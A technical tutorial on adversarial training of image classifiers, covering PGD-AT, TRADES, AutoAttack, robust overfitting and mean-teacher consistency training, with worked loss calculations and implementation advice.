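# Training robust classifiers with an averaged teacher: distillation between clean and adversarially perturbed inputs

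## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and averaged teachers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to see. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates new adversarial examples as the classifier learns and teaches it to label them correctly. This makes the classifier more resistant to attack, but it is slow and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a network trained for too long loses some of the robustness it gained.

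One family of methods tries to reduce robust overfitting with a second network. The developer trains a classifier, the student, and keeps a copy, called the averaged teacher or mean teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The teacher classifies the clean input, the student classifies an adversarially perturbed version, and the loss function penalises the difference between their predictions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, built a defence of this kind from an older technique for learning from few labels. It is hard to tell at a glance how much the teacher's targets help, because adversarial training already makes a network robust, and averaging a network's weights tends to improve it even when the average is not used as a teacher.

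### The attacker and the perturbation budget

A claim of robustness means little until somebody states what the attacker may do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this statement, the threat model, at the start of their method: for every input x they fix a set of allowed perturbations. In most work on images that set contains every change that moves no single pixel value by more than a limit ε, the perturbation budget. If the classifier f gives the correct class y for x, then x′ is an adversarial example when

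$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

with every pixel of x′ still a valid colour value. The norm in the second condition is simply the largest change to any one value.

Robustness is usually tested on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, horses and cars. The attacker's budget is usually 8/255, meaning that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8 in either direction. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only query the network, or craft the attack on another network and hope that it also works on the target.

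The budget is a rough proxy for "looks the same to a person". A slight rotation of a photograph changes many pixels by far more than eight levels, so it falls outside the threat model. Robustness within the budget implies nothing about robustness to such changes.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that the attacker can cause. With θ for the weights, L for the loss (normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) and δ for the perturbation, the objective of Mądry and colleagues is

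$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. No exact solution of the inner problem is practical for a deep network, so the developer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point inside the budget, PGD repeats the update

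$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y) \big).$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitude, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step α. The projection Π then clips any value that has left the allowed range. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, typically with α = 2/255. Ten steps can cover 20/255, and the allowed range is 16/255 wide, so the attack can cross the whole range and still have steps left to change direction. A single step of length ε from the clean image gives the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

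Once the attack has produced x′, training proceeds as usual, with x′ in place of x and the label unchanged. This is PGD-AT, the standard form of adversarial training. Each weight update needs a series of extra gradient computations, so PGD-AT typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues gave experimental evidence that PGD comes near the true worst case. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, which was a landmark at the time but still far from full robustness.

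### The TRADES objective

PGD-AT trains only on attacked images, which lowers its clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) makes this trade-off explicit by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. The natural error is the share that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of a decision boundary.

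Their toy example shows how minimizing natural error can conflict with minimizing robust error. A line is divided into alternating stripes of two classes, each ε wide. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point across a border, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its prediction.

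Their method, TRADES, gives each part a term of its own:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big( f(x) \,\|\, f(x') \big) \Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. (The original paper writes 1/λ for the weight β.) The attack now ignores the label and searches for the point where the network's output differs most from its output on the clean image. It must start from a tiny random displacement, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

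The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with β = 6 reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

The second term of TRADES does not use the label. It penalizes disagreement between the network's predictions on the clean and adversarial images, with the clean prediction as the target. In effect the network is its own teacher, and the target shifts with every weight update because training passes gradients through both predictions. An averaged teacher keeps the penalty but provides a steadier target.

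### AutoAttack as the common yardstick

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. For years, researchers chose and tuned their own attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced part of the problem to PGD itself. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice can leave the attack well short of the worst case. The cross-entropy loss can also make PGD fail. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities) by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions. The network then looks robust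 because the attack cannot get useful gradients from it, a fault known as gradient masking.

AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 iterations. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. Rescaling the logits leaves this loss unchanged.
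- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a random search with a limit of 5,000 queries. It needs only the network's output scores and computes no gradient at all.

An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using different attacks matters because a defence can withstand one attack and fail against another. One network in the study kept 89.5% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% against Auto-PGD with the ratio loss.

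Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Sound defences lost less. The PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, and TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%. The choice of attack can therefore change the result by about three points even for a sound defence, so one method's PGD-10 figure and another's AutoAttack figure are not comparable. This is why researchers report robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein offered it as the minimal test for a new defence, and it does not replace an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence.

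### Robust overfitting

A deep network's test accuracy normally holds or slowly rises long after the network has fitted its training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during long adversarial training, accuracy on adversarially perturbed test data instead falls substantially.

Their main experiment repeated PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, with cuts in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) at epochs 100 and 150, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Shortly after the first cut, robust error on the test images, measured under PGD-10, dropped sharply to 43.2%, but then it began to rise. The second cut did not reverse the rise, and the error was 51.4% at the end of training. Robust error on the training images fell throughout. Zhang, Gao and colleagues saw the same timing with a ResNet-18, where the gap between robust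 accuracy on training and test data stayed near zero for 100 epochs and opened after the first cut.

Robust overfitting occurs on more than one data set. The table gives the robust test errors that Rice and colleagues measured when the budget limits how much each pixel value can change.

| Data set | Budget | Best robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
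| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

TRADES also overfits. In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) to 50.6% at the end of training. The published TRADES result had depended on early stopping, and its apparent improvement over PGD-AT came largely from stopping early rather than from the new training objective. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain PGD-AT early, its robust error was 42.3% with the same architecture and 20-step attack, compared with the 43.4% reported in the TRADES paper. AutoAttack later gave similar results, with 53.4% robust accuracy for their early-stopped PGD-AT network and 53.1% for TRADES, though this comparison is rough because the two perturbation budgets differ slightly.

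Choosing the checkpoint by its test-set score is a form of cheating, because the test data then influence the result. Holding out 1,000 training images and using the robust error on them to decide when to stop avoids this problem with little loss. On a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen in hindsight.

Most other remedies did worse than early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the error rise more gradually, and their best checkpoints were worse. Wider networks had more robust best checkpoints but still overfitted. Without early stopping, the final error was at least 53.0% with penalties on large weights, 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Only training on 500,000 additional images, labelled by another, ordinarily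 trained classifier, clearly beat early stopping. Its best checkpoint had an error of 40.2%, but the error swung so much between epochs that it averaged 47.1% at the end.

Catastrophic overfitting is a separate problem from robust overfitting. It occurs during training with a one-step attack, when the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

Given the finding of Rice and colleagues, a fair evaluation of an averaged teacher must compare it with both the final and the best PGD-AT checkpoints. A method that only prevents the late decline in robust accuracy will beat the final checkpoint by about eight points on CIFAR-10 but will not improve on the best one.

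### Soft labels and distillation

All of these objectives use hard labels, which give the correct class probability 1 and every other class 0. A soft label spreads the probability across classes. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used soft labels to transfer what one network had learned to another, a procedure they named distillation. A trained network, the teacher, produces probabilities for each training example, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. The small probabilities carry information that a hard label lacks. In their example, a good classifier will very rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. To bring out these differences, they divided the logits by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities; a higher T gives a flatter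 distribution. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on hard labels alone and 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a larger network, which made 67.

Student and teacher need not differ in size. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) also sets out a useful equivalence: at temperature 1, training on the true label and on the teacher's prediction together is the same as training on a single soft label that mixes them,

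$$\tilde{y} = (1-\rho)\, y + \rho\, f(x;\theta_t),$$

where θ_t stands for the teacher's weights and ρ, the mixing ratio, is the teacher's share. Suppose the true class is dog and the teacher gives 0.6 to dog, 0.3 to cat and 0.1 to deer. With ρ = 0.5 the student's target becomes 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Label smoothing, a common trick that moves a little probability evenly to all classes, corresponds to a teacher that gives every class the same probability whatever the image.

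*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot et al., 2015) proposed distillation as a defence in its own right. Stronger attacks later defeated it, so soft labels alone are not evidence of robustness.

### Where the averaged teacher came from

The averaged teacher came from semi-supervised learning, where only a few of the many training examples have labels. An ordinary classification loss requires labels, but a consistency loss can also use unlabelled images, because two slightly different versions of the same image should receive the same prediction whatever the correct label is. Later methods differ in how they alter the image and where the target prediction comes from.

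Random noise is the easiest way to alter an input, but training with it leaves a network sensitive in the few directions that matter most. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore searched for the worst direction. Adversarial training at the time needed the label to define that direction. Virtual adversarial training instead uses the network's current prediction and looks for the small perturbation that changes it most, which one extra gradient computation approximates well enough. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), a fuller account, reports that a network trained with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images had a test error of 18.6% with random perturbations and 14.9% with virtual adversarial ones. The loss looks much like the second term of TRADES, which came later, but Miyato and colleagues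 aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, though they also examined robustness to their own perturbations.

The Π-model, from Laine and Aila's *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016), passes each image through the network twice, with different random shifts and different dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), and penalises the squared difference between the outputs. The weight of this penalty has to rise slowly from zero, over 80 epochs in their experiments, because otherwise the network can settle into a solution that doesn't separate the classes. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the Π-model cut the test error from 34.9% to 12.4%.

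Its targets each came from a single noisy evaluation, and it needed two passes per image. Temporal ensembling, from the same paper, removed both drawbacks by storing a running average of the network's past predictions for every training image and using that average as the target. On SVHN with 500 labels, the error fell from 6.7% to 5.1%, although on CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.2 points. However, the method had to keep a table of predictions for the whole training set, and each entry changed only once per epoch, so on a large data set the targets lagged far behind the network.

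Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, solved this by averaging the weights and leaving the predictions alone. After every training step the teacher's weights θ_t move a little towards the student's weights θ_s:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_s.$$

This is an exponential moving average, and η is the decay rate, the share of the old teacher kept at each update. At η = 0.999, the value used for most of training, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. The teacher updates after each step, needs no stored predictions, and can produce a target for any image, including a new one. Gradient descent updates only the student. A better target matters because a network that trains on its own mistaken predictions may reinforce them, which *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes as a form of confirmation bias.

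Tarvainen and Valpola used averaged weights at test time for all their own networks, including those without an averaged teacher, so their results show what the teacher adds beyond weight averaging. On SVHN with 250 labels, the error was 27.8% with training on the labels alone, 9.7% with the Π-model and 4.4% with the mean teacher. Since both of the last two used averaged weights at test time, the drop from 9.7% to 4.4% came from the mean teacher's better targets.

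With all the labels available, however, the advantage disappeared. On SVHN, the Π-model and the mean teacher both had an error of 2.5%. On CIFAR-10, their errors were 6.1% and 5.9%, and plain supervised training did no worse, at 5.8%. Adversarial training normally has a label for every image, so the mean teacher's semi-supervised results give little reason to expect it to help there. The case for using it has to rest on a problem that clean, fully labelled training doesn't have, and robust overfitting is the obvious candidate.

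## The training step, worked through

Zhang and colleagues call their procedure PGD-AT+MT, where MT stands for mean teacher. It keeps all of PGD-AT and adds a second loss term and a second set of weights. Each addition is easy to remove separately, which makes the procedure a good reference for judging what the teacher's targets contribute.

### The objective

The student's weights θ_s solve

$$\min_{\theta_s} \sum_{i} \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big[ L\big(f(x_i';\theta_s),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{cons}}\big(f(x_i';\theta_s),\, f(x_i;\theta_t)\big) \Big],$$

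where f gives probabilities. L is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction on the attacked image and the true label, exactly as in PGD-AT. L_cons, the consistency loss, measures how far that same prediction lies from the teacher's prediction on the clean image, and λ sets its weight. Zhang and colleagues use a squared error for L_cons in preference to the KL divergence.

The maximum is outside the bracket, so it applies to both terms. During training, the attack searches for the perturbation that most increases their weighted sum. Code that attacks only the cross-entropy and adds the consistency loss afterwards implements a different method, because it does not train on the worst case of the combined loss.

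Clean images enter the objective only through the teacher. The student trains on attacked images from the first epoch to the last.

### From the attack to the teacher's update

The published algorithm describes the step for one image at a time. In practice, each step processes a batch of images (128 in these experiments) and averages their losses.

The printed order is attack, student update, teacher update, and the teacher's prediction appears inside the attack loop. Working code should query the teacher before the attack starts, because the attack uses f(x; θ_t) as its reference point. The clean image and the teacher stay fixed during the attack, so one query per batch is enough, and the student's update can reuse the result. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) also places the teacher query before the attack. Its method, ADR,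 mixes the teacher's prediction into the label instead of adding a loss term, but it also needs only one query per batch.

Both networks must see the same random crop and flip of the image. In Tarvainen and Valpola's original mean teacher, the student and teacher each received their own random noise, and training reduced the disagreement it caused. In PGD-AT+MT, the attack causes the disagreement, and it starts from the same image that the teacher has classified.

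**The attack.** A uniformly random point inside the budget gives the starting value of x′. Ten PGD steps of 2/255 follow, each along the gradient of the full loss:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\Big( x' + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{x'} \big[ L(f(x';\theta_s), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{cons}}(f(x';\theta_s), f(x;\theta_t)) \big] \Big).$$

The teacher's output depends on x and is constant with respect to x′. Every gradient in the loop therefore runs through the student alone.

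**The student's update.** With r for the learning rate, gradient descent on the finished adversarial example gives

$$\theta_s \leftarrow \theta_s - r\, \nabla_{\theta_s} \big[ L(f(x';\theta_s), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{cons}}(f(x';\theta_s), f(x;\theta_t)) \big].$$

In the paper, this line uses the gradient with respect to the input x′, which is evidently a misprint. That gradient has one entry per pixel value, so subtracting it from the weights makes no sense. The corresponding line of Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses the gradient with respect to θ_s.

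No gradient flows into the teacher. Tarvainen and Valpola use the same rule, unlike the Π-model, which sends gradients through both of its predictions. Implementing this means turning off gradient tracking when querying the teacher and keeping its weights out of the optimiser. If gradients did reach the teacher, training could reduce the loss by moving the teacher's clean prediction towards the student's attacked one, so a successful attack would also shift the target.

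**The teacher's update.** The training step then updates the teacher's moving average with the student's new weights, which make up 0.1% of the result at the recommended decay rate of 0.999.

The developer sets the epoch at which the consistency loss starts. Before then, the algorithm omits this loss from both the attack and the student's update, so training is plain PGD-AT.

At the end of training, the algorithm returns the teacher and discards the student. No attack during training targeted the teacher, since each adversarial example used the student's current gradients. Anyone testing the finished classifier has to attack the teacher's own weights, because perturbations made against the student would only measure how well an attack transfers from the student to the teacher.

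Returning the teacher also mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of the targets. Two settings of the same algorithm pull these apart:

- With λ = 0, the attack and the student's update are those of PGD-AT, and the algorithm returns an average of the student's weights. This is weight averaging without any targets from the teacher.
- With η = 0, the teacher is an exact copy of the current student. The consistency loss remains and the averaging disappears. Tarvainen and Valpola describe this setting as a variation of the Π-model that sends gradients through the student's prediction only.

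If PGD-AT+MT is compared with the final, unaveraged weights of ordinary PGD-AT, any gain from averaging will be attributed to the targets. The proper baseline is the run with λ = 0, which requires no more than a normal PGD-AT run plus a copy of the weights.

### One image, three classes

Suppose there are three classes and class 1 is the true one. The teacher classifies the clean image correctly, but the attack causes the student to classify the perturbed image as class 2.

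| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher on the clean image | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student on the attacked image | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The cross-entropy is

$$L = -\ln 0.4 = 0.916.$$

The summed squared difference between the two rows is

$$(0.4-0.7)^2 + (0.5-0.2)^2 + (0.1-0.1)^2 = 0.18.$$

Zhang and colleagues use λ = 30 for their ResNet-18 after a gradual ramp-up, which makes the consistency term 30 × 0.18 = 5.4. That is 85% of the total loss of 6.316. If the code averages the squared differences over the three classes instead of summing them, the consistency term is 1.8 and the total loss is 2.716.

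Gradients show the effect on the student more directly than losses do. The next table gives the gradient of each loss term with respect to the student's logits on the attacked image. Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a negative entry means the logit rises.

| Term | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
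| Consistency, λ = 30, summed | −7.92 | 8.10 | −0.18 |
| Consistency, λ = 30, averaged | −2.64 | 2.70 | −0.06 |

Both losses push class 1, the true class, up and class 2 down. The summed consistency term pushes class 1 up about 13 times as strongly as the cross-entropy does, and the averaged one about four times as strongly. The cross-entropy also pushes class 3 down, because the hard label assigns it zero probability, but the consistency term barely changes it, because the student and teacher already agree on that class.

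When the student's prediction matches the teacher's at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the consistency gradient is zero, but the cross-entropy still pushes the true class towards a probability of 1. For a fixed teacher, the summed loss is smallest when the student gives the true class a probability of 0.716, and the averaged loss when it gives 0.745. The PGD-AT loss is smallest at 1. At λ = 30, the teacher's prediction is therefore the main target, and the label shifts it only slightly.

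This helps as long as the teacher is right. Suppose the teacher had predicted (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for the clean image, with the student's prediction unchanged. The summed consistency gradient on the true class would then be +5.28, which outweighs the cross-entropy gradient of −0.60, so the update would lower the correct logit. The attack maximises the same loss, so it would also favour perturbations that make the student more likely to choose the true class, because those move its prediction away from the teacher's. Averaging over the classes weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it. Zhang and colleagues leave the consistency loss out of early training because the student's predictions are still inaccurate then, and a teacher averaged from inaccurate students provides little useful guidance.

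### Summing or averaging over the classes

The factor of three in the example comes from a coding convention that is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues call their consistency loss a mean squared error but write it as

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \| f(x';\theta_s) - f(x;\theta_t) \|^2,$$

which is a sum over the classes with no division. Laine and Aila divide by the number of classes C in their pseudocode. Tarvainen and Valpola write the undivided form in their main definition and the divided one in an appendix. The mean-squared-error function in a standard library such as PyTorch divides by default.

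A developer who copies λ = 30 from the paper and calls the library function may therefore give the teacher term much less weight than the equation does. Averaging the loss over classes at λ = 30 is equivalent to summing it at λ = 3 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and at λ = 0.3 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. To reproduce the printed equation with an averaging function, λ would have to be 300 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on CIFAR-100.

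It isn't clear which reading Zhang and colleagues intended. The averaged reading is plausible because Laine and Aila, who divided by C, had already used a maximum weight of 30 with the same Gaussian-shaped ramp-up for most of their temporal ensembling runs. But Laine and Aila raised the weight to 100 for their basic CIFAR-100 runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues report a single value for both CIFAR data sets, which is easier to explain if the loss is a sum.

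The library's summing option is not a safe alternative, because it usually sums over the batch as well as the classes. With 128 images and an averaged cross-entropy, the consistency term would be 128 times too large. The reliable solution is to sum the squared differences over the classes, average over the images, and report this convention along with λ. Logging the two loss terms separately provides a quick check. The summed squared difference between two probability vectors is at most 2, so at λ = 30 the consistency term is at most 60 per image. If the squared differences are instead averaged over ten classes, the maximum is 6.

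### The difference from TRADES

In TRADES, a single network makes both predictions, and the cross-entropy applies to the clean image instead of the attacked one. The most important difference is that gradients also reach the clean prediction.

With the same numbers, a single network gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked one. The clean cross-entropy is 0.357 and the KL divergence is 0.208, so with the usual weight β = 6 the TRADES loss is 1.608. A gradient step on this loss moves the two predictions toward each other. On the attacked image, this correctly raises the probability of the true class. On the clean image, the two terms conflict. The cross-entropy contributes −0.30 to the gradient with respect to the true class's logit and the penalty contributes +1.47, so the step makes the network *less* confident in its correct answer.

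In PGD-AT+MT, the clean prediction comes from the teacher, which gradient descent does not update, so only the attacked prediction can change within a step. This protects the clean prediction only temporarily, because the teacher is an average of past students. If the student grows less confident over thousands of steps, the teacher will too. An averaged teacher therefore delays the compromise that TRADES makes immediately, and experiments are needed to determine whether the delay helps.

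Zhang and colleagues also trained an intermediate version that added the consistency loss to PGD-AT but used the network as its own teacher. With the squared error, this version had lower clean accuracy than plain PGD-AT, which they give as a reason for using a separate, averaged teacher. Their method can also be combined with TRADES. The student is then trained to make its prediction on the attacked input match both its own clean prediction and the teacher's.

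### What the teacher costs

An averaged teacher adds very little time to adversarial training, because the attack already takes up most of it. Wu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the network for PGD-AT with a ten-step attack, ten of each to find x′ and one of each to update the weights. Querying the teacher adds one forward pass and no backward pass, which brings the total to 12 forward and 11 backward.

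They also timed an epoch of each method on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The count and timings are for ADR, but PGD-AT+MT needs the same extra pass. WRN-34-10 is a much larger network than ResNet-18, and TinyImageNet-200 has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images.

| Data set | Network | PGD-AT | PGD-AT with ADR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 81 s | 83 s | 2.5% |
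| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 575 s | 610 s | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 81 s | 83 s | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 586 s | 598 s | 2.0% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 584 s | 593 s | 1.5% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | WRN-34-10 | 4,356 s | 4,594 s | 5.5% |

Images in the two CIFAR data sets are the same size, so the work for the larger network is nearly identical, yet the increases are 6.1% and 2.0%. The timings evidently have a few per cent of noise, so the differences between rows mean little. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, two extra seconds an epoch add about seven minutes over a 200-epoch run of four and a half hours.

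The teacher also needs memory for a second copy of the weights, but weight averaging already requires that copy, so computing the targets adds only a forward pass through the teacher. That pass stores no intermediate results because training does not backpropagate through it.

These figures assume one teacher query per batch. A programmer who follows the printed PGD-AT+MT algorithm literally will query the teacher at each of the ten attack steps and again for the student's update, although the targets are identical every time. That takes 22 forward passes instead of 12 and, if a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one, lengthens training by roughly a third.

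## Setting up the averaged teacher

A developer using this training step still has to decide how far back the teacher's average reaches, when the student starts to learn from the teacher, how to keep the teacher's normalisation layers correct, and which of the two networks to deploy. Good choices help, but none of them keeps the teacher from getting worse if the student has been getting worse for many epochs.

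### From decay rate to memory

The decay rate η is easier to judge as a length of time. A student from k steps ago contributes the share (1 − η)η^k to the teacher, so every step shrinks each older contribution by the factor η. The half-life, the number of steps in which an old contribution shrinks by half, is

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \eta} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-\eta}.$$

On CIFAR-10, a batch size of 128 gives 391 steps per epoch.

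| η | Half-life in steps | Half-life in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.18 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 0.35 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1.8 |
| 0.9995 | 1,386 | 3.5 |

With the same η, the half-life in epochs changes with the batch size. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) also uses η = 0.999, but with 512 images per batch an epoch has about 98 steps, so the half-life is about seven epochs. Keeping it at 1.8 epochs with that batch size would require η = 0.999⁴, or about 0.996.

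Zhang and colleagues compared η = 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 on CIFAR-10, with λ fixed at 30. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank as η rose, and 0.999 also gave the highest robust accuracy on test images under PGD-10. They attribute this to the student's very slow improvement after the first cut in the learning rate, which means its older weights are still worth including and a longer average makes a more accurate teacher. But 0.999 was the highest value they tried, and its half-life is under two epochs, so a higher value might do better.

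A short memory makes sense while the student is improving quickly. For this reason, *Self-Ensembling with GAN-based Data Augmentation for Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), which trains networks to label every pixel of an image, uses η = 0.99 for the first 37,000 steps and 0.999 afterwards. In PGD-AT+MT, a single value of η is enough because the consistency loss starts only after about 39,000 steps, when the student is no longer improving quickly.

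Averaging also interacts with the learning rate. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx, 2024) reports that averaged weights perform well early in training and gives this as part of the reason they make good teachers. Averaged weights also need less learning-rate decay, because averaging already removes some of the noise that a lower learning rate would remove. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), adversarial training with extra unlabelled images reached 58.4% robust accuracy with stepwise learning-rate cuts and 57.9% with a smooth cosine schedule. With weight averaging and a larger network, the cosine schedule was better by 0.24 points. Because the network changed too, this is only a hint that a schedule tuned without averaging may not be the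 best one with it.

### When to switch on the consistency loss

Zhang and colleagues also tested when the student should start learning from the teacher. They tried increasing λ gradually from epoch 1, increasing it in the same way from epoch 100, and starting it at full strength at epoch 100. The last column gives the difference between robust accuracy under PGD-10 on training and test images at the end of training.

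| Start of the consistency loss | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1, with ramp-up | 79.46% | 54.43% | 49.63% | 13.23 |
| Epoch 100, with ramp-up | 83.56% | 56.25% | 50.75% | 17.41 |
| Epoch 100, without ramp-up | 81.75% | 55.94% | 50.55% | 16.24 |

Starting at epoch 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.1 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points. It also produces the smallest gap, which shows that the gap is a poor target for tuning, because a network can narrow it by doing worse on the training images. The ramp-up adds 1.8 points of clean accuracy but only 0.2 points under AutoAttack, which is too little to rely on without repeated runs.

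The usual ramp-up multiplies λ by exp(−5(1 − x)²), where x rises from 0 to 1 over the ramp. The factor starts at 0.007 and is only 0.29 halfway through, so the ramp's length matters, but Zhang and colleagues do not state it. A slow ramp may also help by keeping λ low just after the learning-rate cut. Rebuffi and colleagues saw the robust accuracy of their averaged network dip at that point, because the average mixed very different weights from before and after the cut. With η = 0.999 and a batch size of 128, weights from before the cut still make up half of the teacher after 1.8 epochs and a tenth after six.

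Zhang and colleagues' rule is to start at the first learning-rate cut, here epoch 100. Their SVHN runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate continuously and so has no first cut. With such a schedule, a developer can run plain PGD-AT once, note the epoch when robust accuracy on held-out images starts to fall behind robust accuracy on the training images, and start there.

### Batch-normalisation statistics

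Most image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals by their mean and standard deviation. During training, the layers compute these statistics from the current batch. At test time, they use running estimates stored during training. The averaged teacher produces different signals from the student, so it needs its own running estimates. Code that averages only the trainable weights will not provide them, because the running estimates are not trainable weights.

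In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021) recompute the statistics after each averaging by passing the training images through the averaged network. They were surprised to find that clean images gave similar final performance to attacked ones, even though the network has to classify attacked images. Clean images are also much faster to use. A ten-step attack on the whole training set takes almost as long as another epoch of training, while a clean pass takes about 3% of an epoch, if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one.

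The teacher updates 391 times per epoch, so recomputing its statistics after every training step would still be far too slow. During training, the teacher can normalise with the statistics of the current clean batch or keep a moving average of the student's estimates. Its statistics can then be recomputed before testing with one pass over the clean training images.

### Teacher or student

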